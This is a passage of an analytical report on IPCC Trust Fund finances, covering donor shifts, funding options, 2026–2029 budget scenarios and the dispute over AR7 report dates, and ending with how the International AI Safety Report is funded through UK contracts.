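The cash estimates show the fund taking in more money in every later year of this period than in 2016 or 2017. The booked figures alone would suggest that fundraising collapsed after 2018 and reached its lowest point in 2020, below the 2016 level. The cash estimates could be off by a few hundred thousand francs because the notes don't cover every conditional grant, but an error of that size would not change the overall pattern.

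In February 2018 the IPCC estimated that finishing the sixth assessment cycle would cost CHF 38.4 million from 2018 to 2022. It raised about CHF 38 million in those five years, measured either as booked income or as cash received. It also avoided a lot of travel because of the pandemic, and by January 2025 its cash balance had grown to CHF 17.8 million, more than three times its level at the start of 2018.

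### Who took over from the United States

The United States resumed its contributions in 2018, but they never returned to CHF 1.96 million. Comparing the seven years before the cut with the seven years starting with it evens out variation in when contributions were recorded.

| Donor | 2010–2016 (CHF million) | 2017–2023 (CHF million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 13.7 | 5.6 | −8.2 |
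| European Union | 2.6 | 7.8 | +5.1 |
| France | 1.6 | 6.3 | +4.7 |
| Norway | 1.8 | 5.7 | +3.9 |
| All others | 15.9 | 26.1 | +10.2 |
| Total | 35.7 | 51.4 | +15.7 |

The increase from other donors was nearly three times the American decrease. Not all of the increase replaced American money, because the sixth cycle had three special reports as well as the main ones and the IPCC was asking for more money anyway. But the EU, France and Norway alone more than covered what the United States had stopped giving.

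This left the fund dependent on different large donors, but not many more of them. The EU, France and Norway gave 38 per cent of the money from 2017 to 2023. In 2023 the EU alone gave 36 per cent, more than the average American share since 1989. In 2024, when the IPCC again spent more than it received, the EU's recorded contribution was under CHF 40,000.

### Eight ways to fund the IPCC

The Panel had set up a task group in Guadalajara to find steadier funding, with IPCC vice-chairs Thelma Krug of Brazil and Youba Sokona of Mali as co-chairs. The fundraising campaign was meant to get the sixth assessment finished. According to the IPCC's *Ad-Hoc Task Group on Financial Stability (ATG-Finance)*, the task group was to look beyond that assessment and consider new kinds of funding.

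It came up with eight options:

- a mixture of voluntary and assessed contributions, as elsewhere in the UN system
- larger voluntary contributions from governments
- assessed or mandatory contributions, in other words dues
- crowdfunding
- money from scientific, research and philanthropic institutions
- money from UN bodies and international financial institutions
- money from companies
- a meeting of well-disposed donors

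The case for dues is that the IPCC would know its income in advance and more countries would share the cost. According to the IPCC's *Pros and Cons of the Funding Options* (2017), which some members of the group compiled, dues would also carry no risk of a conflict of interest. But the Panel would have to change its rules, and governments that provide staff and premises would want credit for that support. Germany doubted that any scale of dues could fairly balance money against support in kind. Japan wanted its payments for the task force's unit counted toward its dues.

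Poorer countries objected to the expense. Saint Lucia said it was heavily indebted and feared another obligation. Canada thought some countries might stop taking part in the IPCC's work altogether. But the poorer countries would probably have owed very little. If the Trust Fund's 2017 spending had been divided under the 1996 draft scale, the smallest members would have paid about CHF 550 each and the United States at most CHF 1.4 million, less than it gave in 2016. The larger economies that pay little or nothing would have faced bigger increases.

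Saudi Arabia rejected mandatory contributions of any kind. The United States was surprised to see them on the list, since the Panel had previously decided against them, and asked the task group to remove the detail. The United States gave nothing that year, but it proposed adding a point in favour of voluntary contributions, that they had "raised sufficient funds over 30 year history of the IPCC". Its mandatory contribution would have been modest, so it presumably objected to being obliged to pay. Mandatory contributions wouldn't necessarily have kept its money coming, though a government that stopped paying them would at least have run up a debt.

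Mali, Bolivia and Benin spoke in favour of mandatory contributions in Montreal. None of the three has ever paid a voluntary one. In its answer to a questionnaire a few months later, Mali ranked mandatory contributions seventh out of eight.

### Private money

The dispute over private money was about the IPCC's independence. Sweden was "very disinclined" to let anyone with a vested interest, especially companies, contribute to the core budget. Other countries suggested safeguards for accepting such contributions. Canada suggested a donor policy that kept funders out of decisions about the work programme, the Netherlands suggested a separate fund, and France suggested a ban on earmarking by companies.

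Governments also disagreed about which companies would be acceptable. Saudi Arabia wanted to exclude only the industries the UN already avoids, such as arms, tobacco and gambling, and to give all others an equal chance. Under that rule, an oil company could have paid for the assessment of fossil fuels. Germany wanted to exclude any business connected with the content of the reports, giving renewable energy firms as an example. Germany's rule is more consistent, but it leaves few companies with a reason to donate.

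Foundations and research institutions had more supporters as sources of money. Belgium pointed out that the UN climate convention had received substantial sums from Bloomberg Philanthropies. Italy replied that research institutions were often short of money, and the research network Future Earth argued that taking money away from science would eventually weaken the IPCC. The task group's paper added that accepting outside money would draw attention to governments' failure to pay and so damage the IPCC's reputation. Australia asked for clarification of that point.

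When Lee asked whether governments should remain the only donors, Austria, Switzerland, the Bahamas, Peru and Saudi Arabia said yes. Nicaragua, South Africa, Zambia, Argentina, Chile and Bolivia, none of which had ever paid into the fund, preferred a mix of government and outside money. The United States, France and Mexico were open to a mix, with reservations.

The small size of the Trust Fund is probably the strongest reason for caution. A foundation that gave CHF 1 million in 2017, a small grant for a large philanthropy, would have been the IPCC's biggest donor that year. Critics of a report could easily have used the gift to question it, even if the foundation had never asked for anything. The same gift would attract little attention if the IPCC had an annual budget of several hundred million francs.

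Private donors have contributed little. Those identified in the IPCC's table have given less than CHF 100,000 since 1989, most of it from the Rockefeller Foundation before 2005. The latest is Canada's Trottier Family Foundation, whose money goes to the data centre. Hungary, Poland and Brazil were willing to consider crowdfunding, while Italy warned that it takes skill and could be expensive. The closest entry in the accounts to a crowdfunded gift is CHF 50 from T. Novak in 2018.

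### Funds, banks and the reserve

Several governments hoped for money from the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries. British experts advised against asking. The fund paid for projects, not for secretariats or attendance at meetings, and only through organisations that had passed a lengthy accreditation. Britain wanted the task group to say so plainly, because it expected that some governments would otherwise insist on exploring the idea and delay a decision until the next session. In Montreal, Mexico, Italy and Belgium proposed approaching the fund, and the Panel deferred the decision to its next session. The Green Climate Fund does not appear among the contributors up to June 2025.

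Lee also wrote to the UN Secretary-General in January 2018 to ask about support from the UN's regular budget. By early March he had received no reply.

The eight options did not include a rule for the reserve, although the IPCC had just relied on it to get through the year. The task group's draft called for rebuilding and maintaining it. Germany asked how large the reserve should be, whether the IPCC needed one at all, and what would happen if the balance fell below zero. It is sensible to settle such questions before a crisis, but the Panel had left them open since 1996. The 2017 deficit was only a mild test of the reserve because, even if no other donor had raised its contribution, the fund would have needed about CHF 2.7 million from its reserves that year and could have continued at that rate for roughly two years.

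### Why the Panel chose none of the options

The Panel left Montreal without choosing among the eight options and extended the task group's mandate. In January 2018 the Secretary gave every government ten days to rank the options. Twenty-two governments had replied by the end of February, and the IPCC (2018) published their rankings.

Fifteen of the 22 governments that replied ranked larger voluntary contributions first. Five preferred a mixture of voluntary and assessed contributions, and two, Sweden and Mongolia, preferred assessed contributions alone. Twelve didn't rank money from companies at all, and only Thailand ranked it as high as third. The United States did not reply. The co-chairs thought 22 replies were too few to support any recommendation. In March the Panel noted that the finances for the next few years had improved, agreed that the longer-term problem remained, and extended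 the mandate again.

The group then wrote to its members to ask what stopped governments from paying, and twelve answered. The IPCC (2018) summarised the replies in August. Since most of the twelve were regular donors, their replies are more useful for learning how to keep contributors than for explaining why 133 countries give nothing.

In their replies, governments raised opposite concerns about fairness. Some thought that larger gifts from existing donors might discourage newcomers. One said that it had little wish to give more while others gave nothing, and warned that regular donors might eventually cut back or stop. One reply proposed a suggested amount for each country, based on the UN scale. This might help with both problems without obliging anyone to pay.

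Governments also faced practical obstacles. Many budget one year at a time, and some cannot legally promise money beyond that, which limits how many can follow the French example. Small countries found meetings expensive to host and wanted earlier notice of them. A few governments were willing to start contributing but didn't know how. Their finance ministries could not easily release money without an invoice, and the IPCC had not sent one because the contributions were voluntary. The co-chairs advised these governments to tell the Secretariat how much they wanted to give, so that it could invoice them. They also suggested hiring an outside finance expert to write a study of the larger options.

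## Cutting costs and passing a budget after contributions fell again

Other donors more than replaced the money that the United States withheld in 2017, but they did not make up the shortfall when contributions fell again from 2024. By late 2026 the Trust Fund was using up its savings fast enough to empty the account around the end of 2028. It also came within a month of having no approved budget for 2027, because governments could not agree on one while they were fighting over publication dates. The Secretariat can't spend money in the bank without the Panel's permission, so the lack of a budget could have stopped the work two years before the money ran out.

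### How income fell to CHF 3.8 million

The IPCC recorded CHF 8.8 million in contributions for 2023, CHF 5.3 million for 2024 and CHF 3.8 million for 2025. The European Union accounted for nearly all of the drop in 2024. Its recorded contribution fell from CHF 3.15 million to CHF 0.04 million, while contributions from all other donors fell by only about CHF 0.4 million in total.

Timing probably explains much of the drop, because the EU's conditional grants have always appeared unevenly in the accounts. They averaged about CHF 1 million a year from 2017 to 2024. If the EU had paid that amount every year, total income would have fallen from about CHF 6.6 million in 2023 to CHF 6.2 million in 2024.

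Timing is a weaker explanation for 2025. In 2023 the fund booked about CHF 4.3 million from contributors other than the EU and the United States, more than its whole income in 2025. Either the EU gave little for a second year or the other donors cut back sharply. The United States, which had given CHF 1.35 million in 2023, stopped paying. The cash balance fell by exactly the difference between spending and contributions in 2025, so the low figure is not a quirk of bookkeeping.

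On 7 January 2026 the American government announced that it would leave the IPCC and many other international organisations. The date comes from *IPCC* (Douglas 2026), an article for EIKE, a German lobby group sceptical of mainstream climate science. The fund lost no further income, since the American payments had already stopped. After the 2017 cut the United States remained a member and resumed paying within a year, but that now looks unlikely to happen again.

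In June, Ermira Fida of the IPCC Secretariat told climate negotiators in Bonn that the fund had received only 19 per cent of the approved 2026 budget, according to the Pacific news service PINA. That is about CHF 2.3 million, which is less alarming than the percentage suggests because the budget was well above what the Secretariat expected to spend. It is also three fifths of what arrived in all of 2025, and more than twice what the fund had recorded by the middle of 2017. Still, there was no sign of a recovery in contributions by the autumn. Douglas, citing the Secretariat, puts current yearly contributions at CHF 3.5 million, slightly below the 2025 level.

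### Nine scenarios for 2026 to 2029

For the Panel's session in Bangkok in March 2026, the IPCC Secretariat combined three levels of spending with three levels of contributions. The "business as usual" spending level uses the Secretariat's lower estimates, not the full budgets. "Significant" cuts would move most author meetings online from 2027, and "severe" cuts would move every meeting online and end several activities.

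| Spending (CHF million) | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 8.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 32.9 |
| Significant cuts | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 26.2 |
| Severe cuts | 8.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 17.4 |

Contributions could match spending, stay at CHF 3.8 million a year, or reach the minimum needed to finish AR7. The minimum allows the fund to draw on its savings but leaves CHF 5 million to close the organisation in an orderly way if necessary. The next table shows the contributions needed each year and the cash left at the end of 2029.

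| Contributions | Business as usual | Significant cuts | Severe cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spending | CHF 8.2m a year on average, 14.7m left | CHF 6.6m a year on average, 14.7m left | CHF 4.4m a year on average, 14.7m left |
| Minimum to finish AR7 | CHF 5.8m a year, 5.0m left | CHF 4.1m a year, 5.0m left | CHF 1.9m a year, 5.0m left |
| Same as in 2025 | CHF 3.8m a year, empty by the end of 2028 | CHF 3.8m a year, 3.7m left | CHF 3.8m a year, 12.5m left |

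The bottom left cell is the important one, because it describes what happens if donors and the Panel both carry on as they are.

| Year (CHF million) | Cash at the start | Contributions | Spending | Cash at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 2027 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| 2028 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 7.6 | −0.1 |

The balance drops below the CHF 5 million reserve in the second half of 2027. It reaches zero at the end of 2028 by only CHF 0.1 million, so the exact date matters little. If the fund spent 2 per cent less than expected over the three years, it would still have some cash at the start of 2029, but it would need CHF 6.7 million for that year and receive CHF 3.8 million.

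The Secretariat puts the "cash shortfall" in this scenario at CHF 17.7 million, the difference between four years of spending and four years of contributions. After using the money already in the bank, the fund would be CHF 3.0 million short of finishing the cycle, or CHF 8.0 million short if it keeps its closing-down reserve. Covering the CHF 8.0 million would take CHF 2.0 million a year, which is almost exactly what the United States gave in 2016, or a little over CHF 10,000 a year from each of the 195 members.

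That would get the IPCC only to the end of AR7. A balance of CHF 5 million would pay for the Secretariat for about a year and a half, and the next cycle would have to begin with new money. The Secretariat therefore recommends that contributions match spending as a general principle. Without any cuts, contributions would have to more than double.

### Why other donors haven't stepped in

Skea expressed less concern about the budget than the Secretariat had in its paper. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), a report on the Bangkok session, he said he was "more confident" about the budget than the "mood music" around it. He thought real difficulties would arise during the cycle only if low contributions coincided with high spending. He added that other countries had stepped in during the first Trump administration and that he saw signs of this happening again.

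Only one of the nine scenarios empties the fund before the end of 2029, which partly supports his view. But that scenario's "low" contributions are what the fund actually received in 2025, and its "high" spending is what the Panel had planned. Someone would have to decide to change course to avoid that outcome, and the Panel makes decisions only by consensus.

In Bangkok, Sweden promised to increase its contribution by 150 per cent and encouraged others to give money or host sessions. If Sweden was still paying about what it paid in 2018, the increase would be worth roughly CHF 170,000 a year, less than a tenth of the missing CHF 2 million.

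Governments seldom explain why they haven't contributed, so the reasons are partly guesswork. One is probably that the fund looked healthier than it had in 2017, when governments heard that the reserves could run out within months. In March 2026 the fund held nearly three times as much as at the start of 2018, and the risk of running out was two budgets away, so finance ministries that plan one year at a time had little reason to hurry.

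Governments were also helping to replace Working Group III's American staff, and some of the money they spent on this might otherwise have gone to the Trust Fund. The EU, one of the donors that rescued the fund after 2017, was now contributing to the shortfall. The Secretariat blames "current geopolitical challenges" in general terms, and the Bangkok session was held during an energy shock caused by war in the Middle East.

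The politics were also worse than in 2017, when President Macron promised the IPCC money at the UN climate conference. At the 2026 conference in Antalya (COP31), governments argued about when the IPCC's reports should appear.

### What each cut would save

If contributions don't rise, the IPCC has to spend less. The Secretariat gives the total saving for each package of cuts but doesn't break it down by measure. The budgets described earlier show roughly how much could be cut.

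| Item | Significant cuts | Severe cuts | Size in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | Online from 2027, with exceptions | All online from 2027 | CHF 7.5m in 2027 |
| Editing in five languages | Summaries and glossaries only | None | CHF 0.66m in 2026, partly for AR6 |
| Publishing and distribution | Far fewer printed copies | No printing | CHF 0.6m in 2028 |
| Communications | Outreach travel down by 50–70%, media training halved, no interns | No outreach travel, training or interns | Just over CHF 0.5m in 2026 |
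| Support for co-chairs | Halved | Ended | CHF 0.2m in 2026 |
| Vacant junior post | Frozen until the end of 2029 | Frozen until the end of 2029 | About CHF 0.15m a year at the office's average cost |

Meetings are the only item large enough to change the outcome, accounting for 60 per cent of the 2027 forecast. If they make up the same share of actual spending, they will cost about CHF 5.9 million of the CHF 9.8 million expected under business as usual. The severe package saves CHF 6.7 million that year, so nearly nine tenths of its saving would come from people not travelling to meetings.

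Cutting translation would save much less, and it would hurt people who don't work in English. Under business as usual, the Secretariat would have every part of the AR7 reports edited and translated in five languages. With significant cuts, it would do this only for the summaries and glossaries, much as the Panel has already accepted for AR6. The severe package drops translation entirely, so a summary that governments had negotiated line by line would come out only in English. Ministries in Peru or Senegal could translate it themselves, but two ministries might translate the same carefully worded sentence differently.

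Cutting outreach would save the Secretariat at most a few hundred thousand francs. The severe package would also end non-essential updates to the IPCC's website. This seems a poor time for such cuts, because the Secretariat is asking for contributions from 133 governments that have never made one.

The CHF 200,000 for co-chairs is enough to give four of the eight CHF 50,000 each, on request. A co-chair whose own government provides a well-staffed office presumably needs it least. The Secretariat would also halve or end funding for the program that countries use to calculate their emissions and the database of factors used in the calculation, both run by the inventory task force. Countries with large statistical offices could manage without these tools more easily than others.

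Freezing the vacant post would not reduce the current staff, but it would leave the office short-staffed through 2028, when it has to organise the approval of the main reports. All three levels of spending include CHF 300,000 a year for WMO's administrative services and are based on the assumption that the Trust Fund stops paying for the data centres in 2026.

With severe cuts, the Trust Fund would spend CHF 3.0 million to 3.1 million a year from 2027. The Secretariat's budget for 2027 is CHF 3.18 million, so the fund would be paying for the Geneva office and almost none of the activities it organises.

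### Moving meetings online

The significant package keeps Panel sessions in person, along with one Bureau session a year, the fourth and last meeting of each working group's authors, the equivalent meetings for the two methods reports, and two meetings of the team that writes the synthesis report. Authors would lose more of their in-person meetings than governments, which would keep most of theirs. This may be the version the Panel is most likely to approve, but AR6's authors strongly preferred to meet in person.

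The pandemic is only a partial test of this arrangement, because Working Group I moved only its last lead author meeting for AR6 online, after its authors had already spent weeks together. AR7's authors met once in Paris. Under the significant package, they would work online from 2027 through the middle of the drafting and meet again at the end, when they would have less opportunity to restructure a chapter or resolve a disagreement between two chapters.

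AR6 showed that the work can be finished online. Working Group I completed its report, and governments approved all three main reports in virtual sessions. Each session took about two weeks, whereas the Secretariat budgets five days for one held in person. Longer sessions make sense when delegates are in many time zones, but they take more of the authors' donated time and the delegates' working time. Meeting online saves the Trust Fund the fares, but employers bear part of the cost of the extra time.

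Virtual meetings save money, but the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's report, as quoted by Carbon Brief, warned that they "run counter to the needs voiced by many countries for inclusivity, equity and capacity". The survey of Working Group I's AR6 authors is consistent with that warning.

Meeting in person also excludes people. Of the 195 members, 106 were represented in Bangkok, and some small countries stayed away because they couldn't spare the money for what they thought would be a routine session. One observer told Carbon Brief that the war in Iran had also made the journey harder. A video call would have avoided both problems. A reasonable compromise might be to hold the Panel's shorter, more routine sessions online and use the savings for author meetings. At the standard rates, a four-day Panel session costs more than Working Group II's second author meeting.

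Keeping costs down would require sessions to stay routine. *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) points out that contentious meetings may raise costs if the Panel needs late nights or extra days.

### The argument about 2028

Since January 2024, governments have disagreed mostly about when to finish the three main AR7 reports. One group wants all three in time for the second global stocktake, which ends at COP33 in late 2028. Another wants the reports on impacts (Working Group II) and mitigation (Working Group III) in 2029. The stocktake is a review of governments' collective progress, held every five years under the Paris Agreement, and it informs their next national targets.

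At the Panel's session in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates reduced seven proposals to four. Bomzan (2026) lists them in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries.

| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
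| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Option 1 keeps the approval dates for Working Groups II and III that the co-chairs had offered in Lima a year earlier. According to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*, the co-chairs had already moved these approvals back by one and two months and lengthened the reviews to meet governments' concerns. Algeria, Jordan, Morocco, Tunisia and Zimbabwe were among the countries that spoke against the revised timetable.

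The case for 2028 is that the reports should be ready when governments need them. The Netherlands said in Bangkok that publishing after the stocktake would "significantly lower" their policy relevance. *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (Varadhan, Reuters, 2026) gives an example of what might be missing: an agreed view of how far some global warming can be reversed. *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock* (UA.News) reports that, after Addis Ababa, nearly 120 of the 664 authors said in an open letter that an assessment can't do its job if it appears after the decisions it is meant to inform. They said they would keep working in the meantime.

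Supporters of 2029 say that developing countries need more time to review the drafts and that a rushed process would leave out research from the global south. Saudi Arabia complained in Bangkok of overlapping reports and back-to-back reviews. Down To Earth's *IPCC fails to agree on climate science report timeline for sixth time* lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus as favouring 2029. These governments also want the IPCC to stay independent of the UN climate negotiations. India objected to the word "delayed" because, in its view, no date had been agreed and the proposed schedule was unusually tight.

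The AR7 schedule is fairly tight. The Bureau chose the authors in August 2025, so under option 1 Working Group I would have 33 months from selection to approval, compared with 43 for AR6, including the three-month extension. Working Group I has the least time, but nobody is asking for more, since all four options put its report in April or May 2028. Working Group III would have 37 months under option 1 and 47 under option 3.

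The later schedule wouldn't do much to space out back-to-back reviews either. Under option 3, governments would have eleven months between the first and second reports, but only three between the second and third. Option 1 has two-month gaps throughout.

Bomzan makes a stronger point against option 1. The technical phase of the stocktake, in which experts review the evidence, is due to end in June 2028, and only Working Group I's report would be ready by then. The other two would reach governments after the technical discussion but before the political decisions at COP33, which weakens the case for hurrying them. There is still a case, because ministers could use the findings in the final negotiations, and a report published in July 2029 would come too late for those.

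Both groups claim to speak for poor countries. The Least Developed Countries, which negotiate as a group in the UN climate talks, want the reports in 2028. Their chair, Adao Soares Barbosa, called the delay a "betrayal" of vulnerable countries. Small island states agree with him, and the Cook Islands said in Bangkok that the co-chairs' timetable already allowed "sufficient time" for reviews. But Kenya has argued for more time and resources so that scientists from developing countries can take part, and several African governments backed the Saudi and Indian side on points of procedure. The argument about capacity is therefore more than an oil producers' excuse, though some who use it have other reasons to dislike the reports. Bart van den Hurk, a co-chair of Working Group II, has said he suspects deliberate delay, according to the Dutch news agency ANP's *IPCC bereikt akkoord over budget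 voor 2027*.

Greater participation would also cost money that the fund doesn't have. Delegates in Addis Ababa discussed paying for a second delegate from each developing country, which the Secretariat thought could raise the cost of completing AR7 by up to a quarter. Douglas reports that the minimum yearly contribution would rise from CHF 5.8 million to between CHF 6.76 million and CHF 7.17 million. The lower figure is consistent with the Secretariat's 2025 estimate for the six approval sessions, spread over three years. The Panel adopted nothing because it hadn't agreed on the budget or the schedule.

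Ending the whole cycle ten months later would add about CHF 2.6 million to the cost of the Secretariat's office alone, over two thirds of everything the fund received in 2025. Ten months is how much later Working Group III's report would finish under option 3 than under option 1.

### How the budget became a bargaining tool

In Lima the Panel had passed the 2026 budget without a schedule, along with a measure that let the authors continue working for another year. This postponed the problem of agreeing on a schedule until the next budget.

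At a February 2026 meeting of the IPCC's Executive Committee, which includes the Chair and the co-chairs, co-chairs from Working Groups I and II asked whether they could safely plan an author meeting for early 2027 when that year had no budget. The minutes (IPCC (2026)) record a suggestion to bring the Panel's autumn session forward to early September to leave more time for the budget, but the session began on 12 October.

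In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia openly linked the schedule to the budget. The schedule wasn't on the provisional agenda, because Skea saw no flexibility among governments and expected little from another discussion. Templeton and Wilkins report that Saudi Arabia insisted on adding it and said that postponing it to the next session risked the Panel not approving the budget. This could have been a threat or simply a forecast. The Panel added the item, which annoyed countries whose delegates had no instructions on it, and spent much of the week debating how to conduct the discussion, but reached no decision.

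The forecast came true in Addis Ababa. On the second day, Skea set up a group to negotiate the schedule, but it did not start serious bargaining until the day before the session was due to end. Some delegates from developing countries and small islands had to catch flights before the talks finished. Skea suspended the session on the evening of Friday 16 October without a schedule or a budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) quotes him calling the outcome a "profound disappointment" and describes the IPCC as facing a "serious funding crisis".

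Douglas, citing the negotiation record, reports that Germany, France, Panama, Belize and the Netherlands complained that other delegations had taken even agreed budget items hostage. His article is hostile to the IPCC and he is a weak source on its motives, but the sequence of events fits the complaint. Delegates had no comparable dispute about the budget itself.

Because the Panel decides by consensus, governments that contribute little money lose little by using this tactic. Saudi Arabia has given the Trust Fund very little and India nothing, yet either can hold up the spending of money that others have given. Donors have no equally easy way to respond. They could withhold contributions until the Panel agreed on a schedule, but this would hurt the authors and the delegates from poor countries first, and it would slow the IPCC down, which is what the donors' opponents are asking for.

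Delay also favours the side that wants a later schedule. Skea had warned in April that publication by the end of 2028 depended on a decision before the end of 2026, so each session that fails to set a date makes the later schedule more likely, even if nobody agrees to it. Failing to pass a budget is riskier for both sides, because it would also stop the travel support that developing countries rely on. Working Group II's lead authors were due to meet in January 2027, and without a budget, those whose fares the Trust Fund pays couldn't have gone.

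### The December compromise

The Panel resumed online on 1 December with only the schedule and the budget left to settle. During the break, governments had argued over the schedule again at COP31 in Antalya. Russia, India and Saudi Arabia opposed having the reports ready for the stocktake, while Kenya, with China's support, asked for more time and resources, according to Europa Press' *El IPCC sigue sin acordar el calendario de trabajo*. The EU and small island states wanted to go ahead without delay.

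After three days of meetings that ran into the early hours of Friday 4 December, the Panel passed a 2027 budget of about CHF 10 million. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos, pero mantiene disputa sobre fechas* reports a French diplomatic source's account of the negotiations. According to the source, the governments opposed to 2028 first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work, but gave up when a coalition from five continents resisted and China joined the majority. France was on the winning side and had an interest in this version of events, but China's change of position would explain why a deal was possible in December and not in October.

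The opponents may still have got part of what they wanted. UA.News' *Кліматична група ООН відклала фінансування ключових зустрічей*, which draws on the specialist outlet Climate Home News, reports that the Panel left the funding of some key meetings for the main reports open until its next session. In the discussion under Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), a reader said they had heard that the decision lets work continue only up to that session, and the Carbon Brief journalist replied that he had heard the same.

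In a more cheerful press release, the IPCC announced that the budget would let it continue "on all planned products", and Skea found the constructive tone of the talks encouraging. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, told the French newspaper Le Figaro that the release was "optimistic", even "misleading". He agreed that the IPCC could continue its work, but "under very difficult conditions".

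The reported CHF 10 million is about a fifth less than the CHF 12.46 million the Secretariat had forecast for 2027. Leaving out some meetings could explain the difference. So could more realistic estimates, since the new figure is close to the CHF 9.8 million the Secretariat actually expected to spend. Passing the budget authorized spending but brought in no new money. If the fund ended 2026 with CHF 9.7 million, as in the worked case, then received CHF 3.8 million in 2027 and spent the whole budget, it would end the year with CHF 3.5 million, less than the reserve it is supposed to keep for closing down.

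The online session showed that governments can agree on a budget without meeting in person, after a week of talks in Addis Ababa had failed. The two meetings are not quite comparable, because by December only four weeks of the year remained and delegates had just two items to deal with, the harder of which they did not settle.

The Panel postponed its decision on the schedule until its session in Singapore in March 2027, three months after the date by which Skea had said he needed one. Delegates there will also have to decide on the meetings left open in December and consider the special report on cities, the first report of the cycle. By then, the people writing the three main reports will have worked for fifteen months without an agreed deadline.

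## How existing international assessments of AI are paid for

Two international groups of experts published assessments of artificial intelligence in 2026. The International AI Safety Report came out in February, and a new United Nations panel released its first report in July. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs one group and co-chairs the other. The groups get their money from very different sources, and only part of it is public.

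### What Britain pays for the International AI Safety Report

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there wanted a shared review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and Britain commissioned Bengio to produce it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter updates came out between the full editions. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates the second, on technical safeguards and risk management, to 25 November 2025.

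Most of what is known about the funding comes from three British procurement notices. DESNZ and DSIT Group Commercial, the purchasing office of two ministries, issued the first, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology issued the second, *International Resource* (2025), and the third (2025), which covers translation. The supplier in the first two is Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio founded.

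| Work | Supplier | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report and first edition | Mila | £200,000 |
| 2026 edition | Mila | £720,000 |
| Translation of the 2026 edition | Acolad | £62,820 |

The two contracts for the 2026 edition total £782,820, or about CHF 0.86 million at CHF 1.1 to the pound. That is roughly an eighth of what the IPCC's Trust Fund spent in 2025. The first contract was much smaller, and the ministries concluded it in August 2024, three months after the interim report appeared. Mila's team must have worked on the interim report before the contract was in place, or under some earlier arrangement.

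For the 2026 edition, Mila had to find, employ and pay the specialists who wrote the text, as well as designers, proofreaders and a copy editor. The department gave Mila the contract without competition. Bengio chairs the report by ministerial appointment. The department wanted the writers to be accountable to him, and thought this would work only if Mila, his own institute, employed them. The department recorded that it had prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment, but the notice doesn't describe the findings. Neither Mila notice mentions a fee for Bengio.

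The largest missing amount is probably the cost of the secretariat. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, hosts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits nine people from the institute as secretariat staff, along with others at Mila. The contracts don't cover the institute's salaries, and the total for those salaries is not public. If all nine people worked full time for a year and each cost £8,000 a month, the total would be £864,000, more than both contracts for the 2026 edition. But they may well have had other duties, so the real cost could be a fraction of that.

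The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on a suitable long-term international home. Until then, the report depends on one host, much as the IPCC's technical support units do. Support for each edition has also been temporary. In 2025 the science minister extended Bengio's appointment by 12 months to deliver the 2026 edition, and according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Mila's contract for that edition was due to end on 31 March 2026.

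### Who writes the report and who comments on it

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Unlike the IPCC's authors, at least some of them are paid to write. The number of paid writers and their fees are not public, but the £720,000 contract limits how much paid work there can have been. At £8,000 a month, it would cover 90 months of full-time work, or nine people for ten months, with nothing left for designers and proofreaders. Divided equally among 100 people, it would come to £7,200 each.

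A small paid team with many part-time contributors therefore seems more likely than 100 well-paid authors. The contributors include people from Oxford and Maastricht universities, the think tanks Demos and the Carnegie Endowment, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models. Employers may have donated some of the contributors' time, in which case this report too costs more than its budget suggests.

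Governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one representative. These 32 advisers are a mix of officials and researchers. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety expert advisory panel members* includes France's national coordinator for AI, the head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and a professor from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. Australia's representative was a research director at its national science agency. The advisers' usual employers presumably pay for their time.

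The secretariat collects the advisers' comments on drafts and coordinates the changes. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the secretariat advises Bengio on whom to recruit as writers, but he makes the final decision. If there is a dispute, he and the secretariat try to build consensus. But Bengio and colleagues say the experts have "full discretion" over the content, so a government can object to a sentence but cannot stop its publication.

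The International AI Safety Report saves a great deal of money by not requiring government approval. At the IPCC's standard rates, one five-day session to approve a working group's report costs CHF 830,000, almost as much as both contracts for the AI report's 2026 edition combined. But the participating governments therefore haven't agreed to the findings. A press release from the Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, describes the report as "backed by" the advisory panel, a weaker claim than approval by the countries that nominated the panel's members.

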